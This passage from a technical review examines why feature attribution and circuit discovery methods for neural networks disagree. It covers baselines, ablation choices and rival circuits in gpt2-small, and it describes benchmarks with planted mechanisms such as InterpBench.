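The choice of baseline alone can change which feature comes first. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, use data generated from a simple formula plus noise. A network that learned it perfectly would compute

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3^2 + x_4$$

The features average 0, 2, 0.5 and 0.4. Take an input with $x_1$ = 1, $x_2$ = 2, $x_3$ = 1 and $x_4$ = 0, for which the output is 4. The scores, worked out by hand, are:

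| Feature | Gradient | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Integrated gradients, average baseline | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| $x_4$ | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Every number is exact, but the top feature is $x_3$ in the first column, $x_2$ in the second and $x_1$ in the other two. $x_2$ scores 2 against the zero baseline and 0 against the average baseline, because its value here equals its average. If $x_2$ were 1, it would score +1 against the zero baseline and −1 against the average one.

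The last two columns differ only for $x_3$. Integrated gradients compares $x_3^2$ with the square of the average, 0.25, while SHAP compares it with the average of the squares, which is 1 for these data. A single average baseline and a distribution of baselines therefore give different scores whenever the model is nonlinear.

Changing the baseline in this formula shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount. Across many inputs, the scores for $x_2$ under the two baselines would therefore correlate perfectly, although the ranking of features within a single input changes. Koenen and Wright found a similar pattern in the defendants' records. Apart from the plain gradient and its variants, the methods correlated highly when compared one feature at a time across people, even though their rankings for individual people often disagreed. They conclude that the disagreement comes mainly from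 how each method measures an effect, rather than from differences in quality. Comparing scores both across inputs and within each input takes little effort and can detect a baseline difference.

Methods that hide parts of an input have the same dependence. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, points out that a method's attributions can shift when only its perturbation settings change. In circuit discovery, the corrupt prompt is the baseline, so using a different corruption changes the measurand.

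### Methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a general account of why the methods differ. They show that eight popular methods all replace the model $f$ with a simple linear model $g$ that imitates it near one input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ after that change. The weights of the best linear model are the attribution scores. Each method has its own distribution of changes, which Han and colleagues call its neighbourhood, and its own loss:

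| Method | Changes to the input | What $g$ must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Added noise, vanishingly small for the plain gradient | The gradient of $f$ |
| C-LIME (a variant of LIME) | Added noise | The output of $f$ |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Scaling the whole input towards zero, only slightly for gradient × input | The gradient of $f$ |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | Switching features off, with different weights on the combinations | The output of $f$ |

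Even when $f$ is linear, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the model's weights, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. A feature with a weight of 2 and a value of 3 therefore scores 2 on the first three methods and 6 on the other five. Han and colleagues confirmed this split with a linear model of life expectancy.

The split also explains much of the pattern of agreement that Krishna and colleagues found on the defendants' records. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradient × input, but pairs with one method from each group disagreed strongly. This held for every model they could test and every statistic. The pattern was weaker on news articles, where all four gradient-based methods agreed more with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP.

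Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve in approximating $f$ over the input space. However well an explanation imitates $f$ in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. The theorem doesn't show that this other neighbourhood matters to anyone, and it is trivial when $f$ is linear, because $d$ is then zero.

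When they tested explanations of a neural network by setting features to zero, the methods that scale features or switch them off did best. When they tested by adding noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A benchmark that uses only one kind of perturbation therefore favours methods based on that kind.

### What a score can't reveal

A precisely defined score isn't useful for every purpose. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large class of methods can't guarantee an answer to such questions.

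The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

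The user wants to distinguish two possible behaviours of the model when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value. For example, the output might rise with the feature or fall. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values that extends beyond $\delta$ on both sides, and the baseline distribution has some probability in the part of that range outside $\delta$.
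- The class of possible models includes every function that shows either behaviour within $\delta$ and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Any rule that chooses between the two behaviours using only the attribution then satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right across all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right across all models with the second. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and no rule offers a better guarantee than that.

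Two models with one feature each show how this happens. In both, the feature's baseline is 0 and its value is 1. Model A outputs the feature itself. Model B's output rises steadily from 0 to 1.2 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, so its output at 1 is also 1. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 in both models, but a small increase in the feature from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

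This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce models like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether scores could predict the direction of a feature's effect, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. No method did well on images, and SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, probably because those tasks concern small changes around the input.

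Later papers sometimes cite the theorem for something it doesn't prove. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both. The theorem isn't about disagreement between methods either, since two methods could agree perfectly and both fail to reveal what the user wants to know.

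*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It argues that an explanation of a single prediction reveals nothing about the model unless the user can assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. In one of their examples, the user wants to know whether changing any of ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Activation patching takes the same approach inside the network by changing activations and recording the result.

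### Checking that two methods are comparable

Researchers need a way to tell a real conflict from a difference in definitions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a short protocol:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and score the same units, such as words or pixels.
2. Compare their baselines and their rules for what the model receives when a feature is absent.
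3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it with a much larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks find no mismatch.

The rule for absent features in step 2 is easy to overlook. Suppose a loan model uses an applicant's income and credit score, which tend to rise together. To remove income, one version of SHAP inserts incomes from the whole population, while another inserts only incomes typical of people with the same credit score. The two versions generally give different values unless the features are independent.

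Much of the evidence above fails these checks. The categorical Jacobian concerns predictions at other positions in the DNA, so it fails the first. The plain gradient has no baseline, so its conflict with SHAP fails the second. Even in Xie and Al-Moubayed's comparison, the baselines don't match completely. Integrated gradients used the average of the 100 background reviews, whereas SHAP used all 100 separately. This is the same difference that gave $x_3$ scores of 0.75 and 0, and it may explain some of the spread on the nonlinear probe.

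Sarpong and Commey also state a stricter principle, under which a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods also share an integration path and a distribution of perturbations. Taken literally, this would make real disagreement almost impossible, because two methods that match in all these respects are nearly the same calculation. The four-step protocol is more useful because it allows two methods to share a target even when one of them measures it incorrectly.

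The protocol applies fairly directly to circuits. Two teams would first confirm that they used the same output measure, units (heads or edges), corrupt prompts and ablation. They would then rerun both methods with more prompts, and with exact patching where feasible.

### Ablation as part of the task

For circuits, the choice of ablation can matter as much as the baseline does for input features. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value, the positions in the text, and whether to ablate whole components or single edges. No two of the seven earlier studies they examined made the same six choices.

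They then retested the hand-made circuit for indirect object identification in gpt2-small. The original study replaced components outside the circuit with their average activity and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. With other reasonable ablation choices, the figure went above 100% or below zero. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised it, while ablating at every position in the text lowered it.

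Even the order of the arithmetic affected the result. The original study averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated a percentage. Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged those, which gave substantially higher figures.

Seth and colleagues cite this work for a reversal in the ranking of discovery methods. An experiment on a tiny transformer shows how the choice of ablation can affect such rankings. Researchers compiled the transformer from a program, so they knew its mechanism. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing the edge's activity with its value on another prompt therefore changes nothing, so under this ablation the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. Replacing the activity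 with zero destroys the position information, so under zero ablation the edge does belong.

An earlier benchmark tested three methods that swap in activity from other prompts, but it used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. None of the methods fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that matched the methods' own kind of ablation, all three recovered it perfectly, on this model and on another compiled one. They had adapted two of the methods to work on edges, so for those two the result applies to the adapted versions.

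Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". For indirect object identification, they suggest zero ablation for researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for those who want only the mechanism that selects the right name. The two circuits should differ, and their average would not be a circuit for either task.

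### Hardness and dietary fibre

Laboratories have long measured quantities, such as hardness, that depend on the procedure used. A Rockwell test presses a cone or ball into a piece of metal and measures how deep it goes. A Vickers test presses in a diamond pyramid and divides the force by the area of the dent. The same hard steel might measure about 60 on the Rockwell C scale and about 700 on the Vickers scale, and neither number is closer to the steel's true hardness. Metrologists call such quantities operationally defined, because the procedure is part of their definition.

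The measured fibre content of a food also depends on the method. The older standard methods digest a sample with enzymes and weigh what is left, which misses much of the fibre made of short molecules, such as inulin. Newer methods include this fibre and give higher values for the same food. Fibre values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method or from methods that laboratories have shown to be equivalent.

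A result defined by its measurement procedure can still be wrong. A worn diamond indenter gives a wrong Vickers hardness number, and laboratories compare results within each hardness scale to catch such errors. Interpretability researchers could run a separate round robin for each fully specified procedure, such as patching with mean ablation on a given set of prompts. They would report a reproducibility figure for each procedure but no consensus value across procedures.

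Results from one procedure can sometimes be converted to the scale of another. Engineers use tables to convert Rockwell numbers to Vickers numbers, but the tables are approximate and apply only to particular kinds of metal. Similarly, a conversion between two attribution methods that works on gpt2-small might fail on another model.

This treatment doesn't suit EAP, which only approximates patching. Treating EAP as a scale of its own would make its approximation error part of what it is defined to measure. Any method could be defended this way, since every procedure is correct if its own output defines the quantity being measured. Hardness scales are worth keeping because they help engineers predict properties such as strength and resistance to wear. An attribution method needs similar support, such as evidence that its scores predict the effects of interventions that weren't used to compute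 them.

### Users with one question

Many users find this view unsatisfying. They have one model and one decision to make, and a list of differently defined scores doesn't help them make it. One data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues accepted that methods produce different values but still wanted "consistent insights" from them. Another described two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed about whether a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

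Without a clear rule, users choose by habit. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7%. Their reasons included how recently a method was published and whether the result matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving them, and only two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was.

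The objection is right that users need one answer, but the question "how important was the bankruptcy?" is ambiguous. A user might want to know whether the bank would have approved the same applicant without the bankruptcy, which can be settled by changing one entry and running the model again. Or the user might want to know how this applicant's score compares with those of typical applicants, few of whom have been bankrupt. That comparison requires a reference population and a rule for handling related features, such as credit score.

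Once the user has fixed the question, the defence that methods measure different things no longer applies. If the bank would have approved the loan without the bankruptcy, an explanation that counts the bankruptcy in the applicant's favour answers that question wrongly, however well it meets its own definition. Similarly, once a team has specified its prompts, output measure and ablation for indirect object identification, it can measure a method's distance from exact patching as an error.

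## The view that a task has no single circuit

On this view, several different circuits can each explain the same behaviour, so even perfect methods could return different circuits for the same task. This could happen even after a team has fixed the prompts, the output measure and the ablation, although those choices give every edge one correct patching score.

### Counting explanations in small networks

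Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. If the data depend only on the sum of two parameters, for example, no amount of data can determine their separate values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to explanations of neural networks. They call an explanation identifiable if no other explanation passes the same tests.

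They trained networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another looks for "first on, second off" and "first off, second on", and accepts either.

The team listed the circuits in the network that computed XOR on their own, then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and listing the groups of neurons that could be carrying out its intermediate steps. They tested a match by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the neurons, and checking whether both gave the same output.

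They found more than one answer at every stage. Many circuits had zero error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. They tested only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and each matched it perfectly in several places.

Explanations with different aims can differ without conflicting, so Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation. The rival explanations therefore answer the same question by the same standard, and a circuit error of zero does not distinguish between them. However, the network had only six hidden neurons, so the result may not extend to language models.

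### Two circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues looked for rival circuits in gpt2-small, where nobody can check every candidate. They used a learned-mask method called DiscoGP and tested each circuit by setting all other edges to zero. After finding one circuit, $R$, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{task}} + a\,L_{\text{size}} + b\,L_{\text{removal}} + \frac{c}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

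The task term favours correct answers, the size term favours small circuits, and the removal term favours circuits whose removal breaks the task. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the balance. In the overlap penalty at the end, $l_e$ is the setting of edge $e$'s dial, $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model. Each edge that the search turns on incurs a penalty, and an edge from the earlier circuit incurs a larger one.

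For indirect object identification, this search produced the two fully accurate circuits, which had a Jaccard index of only 4.1%, about twice the chance value. On eight other datasets, covering English grammar and Python documentation, the pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and their accuracies were at least 91%.

The circuits differ more in their edges than in their nodes. The two circuits for indirect object identification have a node overlap of 64%, but each uses about 70% of the model's nodes, so chance alone would give about 54%.

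Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times for each dataset. For indirect object identification, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one of the 20 circuits and only 11 appeared in all of them, a mutual overlap of 0.15%. When they dropped the penalty and changed only the random seed, the overlap was 0.30%. It was about 1% or less on every dataset.

### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues intersected their circuits until only 11 recurring edges remained. With those edges alone, the model was still correct on over 90% of prompts. An exhaustive search within the 11 found a three-edge circuit with 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to one late attention head, and then to the output.

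The wiring of the three-edge circuit suggests how so few edges can do the task. An attention head's query and key inputs determine how much it attends to each word, and its value input supplies the information it passes on. The circuit feeds only the value input. With the other two at zero, the head should attend equally to every word so far, which includes the wrong name twice and the right name once. The original hand analysis of the task found that this head lowers the scores of names it attends to. The circuit may therefore succeed by lowering the score of whichever name occurs more often, a shortcut that the full model need not use.

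Chen and colleagues also reject the weaker claim that every good circuit needs the same small core. When they deleted each of the three edges from the full model, one at a time, accuracy never fell below 99.8%. Deleting any two lowered it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This is hard to explain if the edges matter only as a chain, because cutting one link should do as much damage as cutting two.

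When Chen and colleagues removed all three edges from their existing circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. A new search that excluded these edges found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. But when they split the prompts by word order, they again found accurate circuits that excluded the three edges and used under 3.5% of the model's edges.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The right answer is always the first name in the sentence in one word order and always the second in the other, so a circuit for a single order can choose by position without detecting which name is repeated. The result shows that two easier tasks have circuits without the core, but the original task still seems to need it.

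### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also argue from theory that rival circuits should be common. Suppose four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the logit difference. The first and last edges together add 5, and so do the middle two, so two circuits with no edges in common have the same effect. A large model has so many subsets of edges that some should produce nearly equal totals.

The proof treats the model as linear around its normal operation, so each edge $e$ adds a fixed list of numbers, $\mathbf{s}_e$, to the outputs. With $N$ prompts and $m$ outputs per prompt, the list has $D = Nm$ entries. If no entry exceeds $B$ in size, a circuit of $s$ edges can't move any output by more than $sB$. The proof divides this range into boxes of width $\delta$, of which there are at most

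$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^D$$

There are $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits with $s$ of the $E$ edges. If that exceeds the number of boxes, $K$, at least two circuits must fall into the same box, and their outputs differ by at most $\delta$ under the linear approximation. If the boxes are crowded enough, some pair of circuits in the same box must also have low overlap. If the full model's answer leads by a margin $\gamma$, any circuit whose outputs stay within $\gamma/2$ of the model's gives the same answers.

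The guarantee holds only up to a certain value of $D$. The proof's simplified graph has one edge for each attention head and MLP layer, or 156 edges for gpt2-small. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits with 78 of these edges, more than for any other size. Even if $\delta$ is as large as the biggest effect of any single edge, these circuits outnumber the boxes only when $D$ is 20 or less, which is enough for one logit difference on each of 20 prompts. For circuits of 1,000 edges in the full graph of 32,491, the limit would be just under 600. Rival circuits can exist above these limits, but the counting argument doesn't guarantee them.

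Sharing a box also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and both could be wrong in the same way. We have to assume separately that they match the full model, so the case for rival circuits depends mainly on the experiments.

### How much comes from the search

The lowest overlaps come from a search that penalizes overlap. Without the penalty, two circuits found with different random seeds overlapped by 18.5% on indirect object identification, roughly 13 times the chance value, and by 20% to 26% on the other datasets. Penalizing overlap is a fair way to prove that rival circuits exist, since one pair is enough. But the 4.1% figure doesn't indicate how much two teams' circuits would overlap if each ran an ordinary search.

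The 20-way intersections are even weaker evidence, because they shrink for any noisy method. Suppose a task had one true circuit of 1,000 edges, and each run of a method had an independent 80% chance of finding each edge. Only about 12 edges would appear in all 20 runs.

The way the intersection shrinks is more informative. When only the seed changed, the first circuit had 897 edges. The first two circuits shared 292, the first ten shared 32, and all 20 shared 20. Three random circuits of this size would share less than one edge on average. A few dozen edges therefore appear in nearly every run, so the circuits look more like a small stable core plus edges that vary between runs than like 20 unrelated mechanisms.

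Deletion is a better test of whether two circuits are separate mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first circuit of the 4.1% pair from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, although the rest of the model still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. If the second circuit were self-sufficient in the intact model, the model should still have been able to do the task. Either both circuits depend on some of the 96 edges they share, or the second works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

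Chen and colleagues say both circuits are active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads found in earlier work, which take over only after the main heads are ablated. But their tests can't fully rule out backups, because they run each circuit with everything else ablated.

Other discovery methods also produce several circuits for one task. ACDC's greedy search depends on the order of the edges, which depends partly on how the attention heads within a layer are numbered. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC removes whichever it reaches first and then has to keep the other. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the heads' order within each layer, ACDC's circuits averaged 353 edges but shared only 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit. Under zero ablation, 302 edges out of 6,951 were common to all runs.

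With Edge Pruning, another learned-mask method, the overlap between circuits for the same task depends strongly on the objective. For indirect object identification, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.064 when the objective concerned only the task's answer, and 0.340 when the circuits had to match the model's full distribution over next tokens. On the Python task, the same change in objective raised the lowest overlap from 0.109 to 0.344.

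Chen and colleagues think the stricter objective only makes the method look stable, by retaining edges that affect the model's output in general but don't matter for the task. Alternatively, the looser objective may leave the measurand underspecified, since there are more ways to rank one name above another than to reproduce the probabilities of all 50,257 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Either way, some of the disagreement comes from the choice of objective, but some remains, since an overlap of 0.340 still leaves most of the edges different.

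### Different circuits, same function

Circuits that differ in structure may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The team drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a natural mix. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples of each in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

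Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index. That could mean models process rare and common words differently. To check, the team added edges from one band's circuit to the edges common to all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the circuit's own band, so the edges that looked specialised to one band helped almost as much on the others.

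The result depends on how researchers combine circuits. The edges common to all five conditions retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. The edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit in every model but the smallest. A strict intersection can therefore make a shared mechanism appear absent, which is another reason to distrust Chen and colleagues' 20-way figures.

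The team also moved the internal state at the final word from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test can detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model must copy a word from the prompt, and after the other it must ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used separate components for the two rules. In those models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and their distinctive edges did not help with the other rule.

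This control is an easy case, because the two rules require different answers. Two mechanisms that always gave the same answer, like the rival XOR algorithms, could pass a transfer test. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for all word positions at once, so transfer would look better than it should if two bands used the same edge at different positions.

A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results, with 94% to 99% transfer between bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC can describe one computation with many different subgraphs. They don't claim that the model contains several complete pathways, because they say only targeted ablation of multiple circuits could show that. For indirect object identification, the deletion result from Chen and colleagues is evidence against separate pathways.

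### Variants of one task

Different circuits sometimes do work differently, because researchers have grouped several tasks under one name. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* covers 32 variants of four tasks, including indirect object identification and addition. The researchers compared variants that differed in one respect, such as word order or the number of people mentioned. They used EAP-IG on three models and kept the top 5% of edges.

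The average overlap between circuits for variants of a task ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of change. Circuits from two separate halves of the same variant's data had an overlap of 0.58, while random sets of edges had 0.026. Much of the range is therefore close to the overlap within a single variant. Only the lower values suggest a difference in mechanism, and even those need a functional test.

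Of the 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that worked on each other's prompts, 86 had circuits that transferred in only one direction, and seven had circuits that transferred in neither. Overlap between circuits was a poor predictor of transfer; median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer at all.

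In one of the seven failures, the only change was to replace names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X". In gpt2-small, the circuit for names had a faithfulness of 0.56 on prompts with labels, compared with 0.83 for the circuit for labels. On prompts with names, the circuit for labels scored 0.60 and the circuit for names scored 0.73. The same change also caused failures in both directions in the two larger models.

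A single faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and the circuit for the boxes scored 0.12 on addition. When the researchers mixed the two datasets equally, EAP-IG returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Nearly all of its edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits. If the two datasets had been labeled as one task, the faithfulness scores would not have revealed the mixture.

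Careful teams might also disagree if a task mixes two mechanisms. Two teams whose prompts contain the mechanisms in different proportions could report different circuits, and each could be right about its own prompts.

### Consequences for a round robin

Organizers of a round robin on circuits should plan for results that fall into clusters. Suppose six teams study indirect object identification, and three find the first of Chen and colleagues' two circuits and three find the second. A majority vote keeps only the 96 edges that the circuits share, which may not perform the task at all. Accepting every edge with at least half the votes keeps all 2,351 edges that appear in either circuit, about twice as many as each circuit has. Neither result is a useful consensus, even though every team submitted a working circuit.

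Organisers therefore need to test function as well as overlap. The two results together suggest different explanations:

| Overlap above chance | Transfer in both directions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | The teams found the same circuit, apart from noise |
| Low | Yes | Several circuits can serve the same function |
| High | No | A few of the edges that differ are essential |
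| Low | No | The mechanisms differ, or the teams' prompts define different tasks |

When circuits with low overlap transfer in both directions, the organisers could publish one circuit from each cluster as alternatives. They could also try a majority core, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, provided it passes its own faithfulness test. Deleting each circuit from the full model would help show whether the alternatives are separate pathways or different descriptions of one.

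Whether the lack of a single circuit is a problem depends on what the circuit is for. Méloux and colleagues (2025) suggest that researchers could settle for explanations that predict a model's behaviour or let them control it. Several circuits could meet that standard. Someone who wants to understand how the model computes its answer may need stricter tests, and the Edge Pruning results suggest that a more demanding objective can narrow the range of candidate circuits.

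Even if a task has no consensus circuit, teams in a round robin can still estimate consensus values for some quantities. Once the prompts and the ablation are fixed, the patching score of a named edge and the error of a named circuit each have one value.

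## The view that methods should be tested on models with known mechanisms

On this view, methods should be tested for accuracy against a known answer, and agreement between them is a poor substitute. Five laboratories that share a contaminated reagent will agree about the lead in a water sample and all be wrong. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *INTERPBENCH* that researchers can't validate any procedure for checking circuits without some networks whose true circuits they know.

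The makers of a reference model know its circuit because they built it in, so they can mark a method's answer right or wrong.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

The most direct way to make a reference model is to write its mechanism as a program. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Tracr compiles a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that carries out the program.

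Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. Tracr builds it from a two-step program. The first step marks each x with a 1 and every other character with a 0, and Tracr turns this step into an MLP layer. The second step averages the marks up to the current position, and Tracr turns it into an attention head. The transformer is not trained, so its circuit follows directly from the program.

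The resulting network hardly resembles a trained one. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of its weights and activations are zero, and that its features never share dimensions, whereas features in ordinary models are thought to do so. A discovery method might succeed on such a network only because it contains so little besides the mechanism being sought.

### Training a network to keep the circuit

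Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers that each have a known circuit but get their weights from training. In 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program. The other performs indirect object identification with a simplified version of the circuit that researchers found by hand in gpt2-small.

The makers start by matching each component of the compiled transformer to one in a new network. An attention head goes to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and an MLP layer goes to the MLP layer at the same depth. The new network has up to four heads per layer, so some of its heads have no counterpart in the program. Training then repeats these steps:

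1. Draw two inputs, a base and a source. For the letter-counting program, they might be "ax" and "xx".
2. Run the compiled transformer on the base, but give one component the value it has on the source. With the marks from "xx", the output at the last position is 1 instead of 0.5.
3. Make the same swap at the matching component of the new network, and adjust the weights to bring its output closer to the compiled transformer's.
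4. Make a swap at a component with no counterpart, and adjust the weights to keep the output correct for the base.
5. Run the new network on the base without any swap, and adjust the weights towards the correct output.

Steps 3 to 5 each have their own loss, and for the 69 models added later the makers simply summed them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\big(H_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\, L_{\Pi(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\big) + \ell\big(y_b,\, L_{U\leftarrow s}(b)\big) + \ell\big(y_b,\, L(b)\big)$$

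$H$ is the compiled transformer and $L$ is the new network. The base is $b$, the source is $s$, and $y_b$ is the correct output for the base. $V$ is a component of $H$, $\Pi(V)$ is its match in $L$, and $U$ is an unmatched component. The function $\ell$ measures how much two outputs differ.

An older training method had no equivalent of step 4, so unmatched components could take part in the computation. Suppose a network should compute 3$x$ + 2. Its matched component outputs 3$x$, and two unmatched ones output $x$ and 2 − $x$. The three outputs always add up to the right answer, and every swap at the matched component gives the expected result. But a swap at either unmatched component also changes the network's output, so the real mechanism is larger than the planted one.

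Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the expected output on every validation input. The models' weights also look far more natural than Tracr's. On one task, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their model's weights and an ordinarily trained network's was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the Tracr model.

Gupta and colleagues then ran five discovery methods on these models and scored them by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that an edge in the circuit ranks above an edge outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, a learned-mask method (p = 0.0004), although an earlier comparison of the two, based mostly on circuits found by hand, was inconclusive. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG wasn't significant (p = 0.10), but a test on 16 models could easily miss a moderate difference, so Gupta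 and colleagues go too far in concluding that EAP-IG is just as good.

### A larger collection

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a network to find circuits in other networks, and they needed more labelled circuits to do so. They applied InterpBench's training method to 30 more programs, but only eight were usable. In 21 cases the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program took too long to compile.

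Adding 84 of the InterpBench models brought the pool to 92 model–task pairs, but they used only 41. They dropped 48 because their circuits duplicated those of eight pairs they kept, one because the released model was defective, and two because they were too closely related to test pairs. An average over all of InterpBench therefore covers far fewer distinct circuits than models.

When the mechanism is known, researchers can also measure how much of it a method misses. The median planted circuit in the 16 test pairs contains 5.7% of the edges. When Tan and colleagues allowed each method no more edges than the planted circuit has, ACDC found a median of 56% of the planted edges and EAP-IG found 58%. The ranking of methods also depended on how AUROC was calculated. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC when the calculation used circuits of ten fixed sizes, but ACDC did when the calculation used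 every available cut-off.

### Images with known relevant pixels

For methods that score input features, the known answer can come from the data instead of the network. Researchers at the PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, have made several image datasets on this principle. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype platform that combines these datasets and scores any method a user submits.

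One group of datasets consists of noisy images with hidden Tetris shapes. In the simplest version, a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right indicates the other, so a correct explanation should highlight the pixels of those shapes. Other versions rotate and move the shapes, multiply them into the background, or make the class depend on the combination of shapes. Another dataset adds three to five artificial lesions to brain scans of healthy adults, and the network has to tell regular lesions from irregular ones. Tabular and language benchmarks were still planned in 2024.

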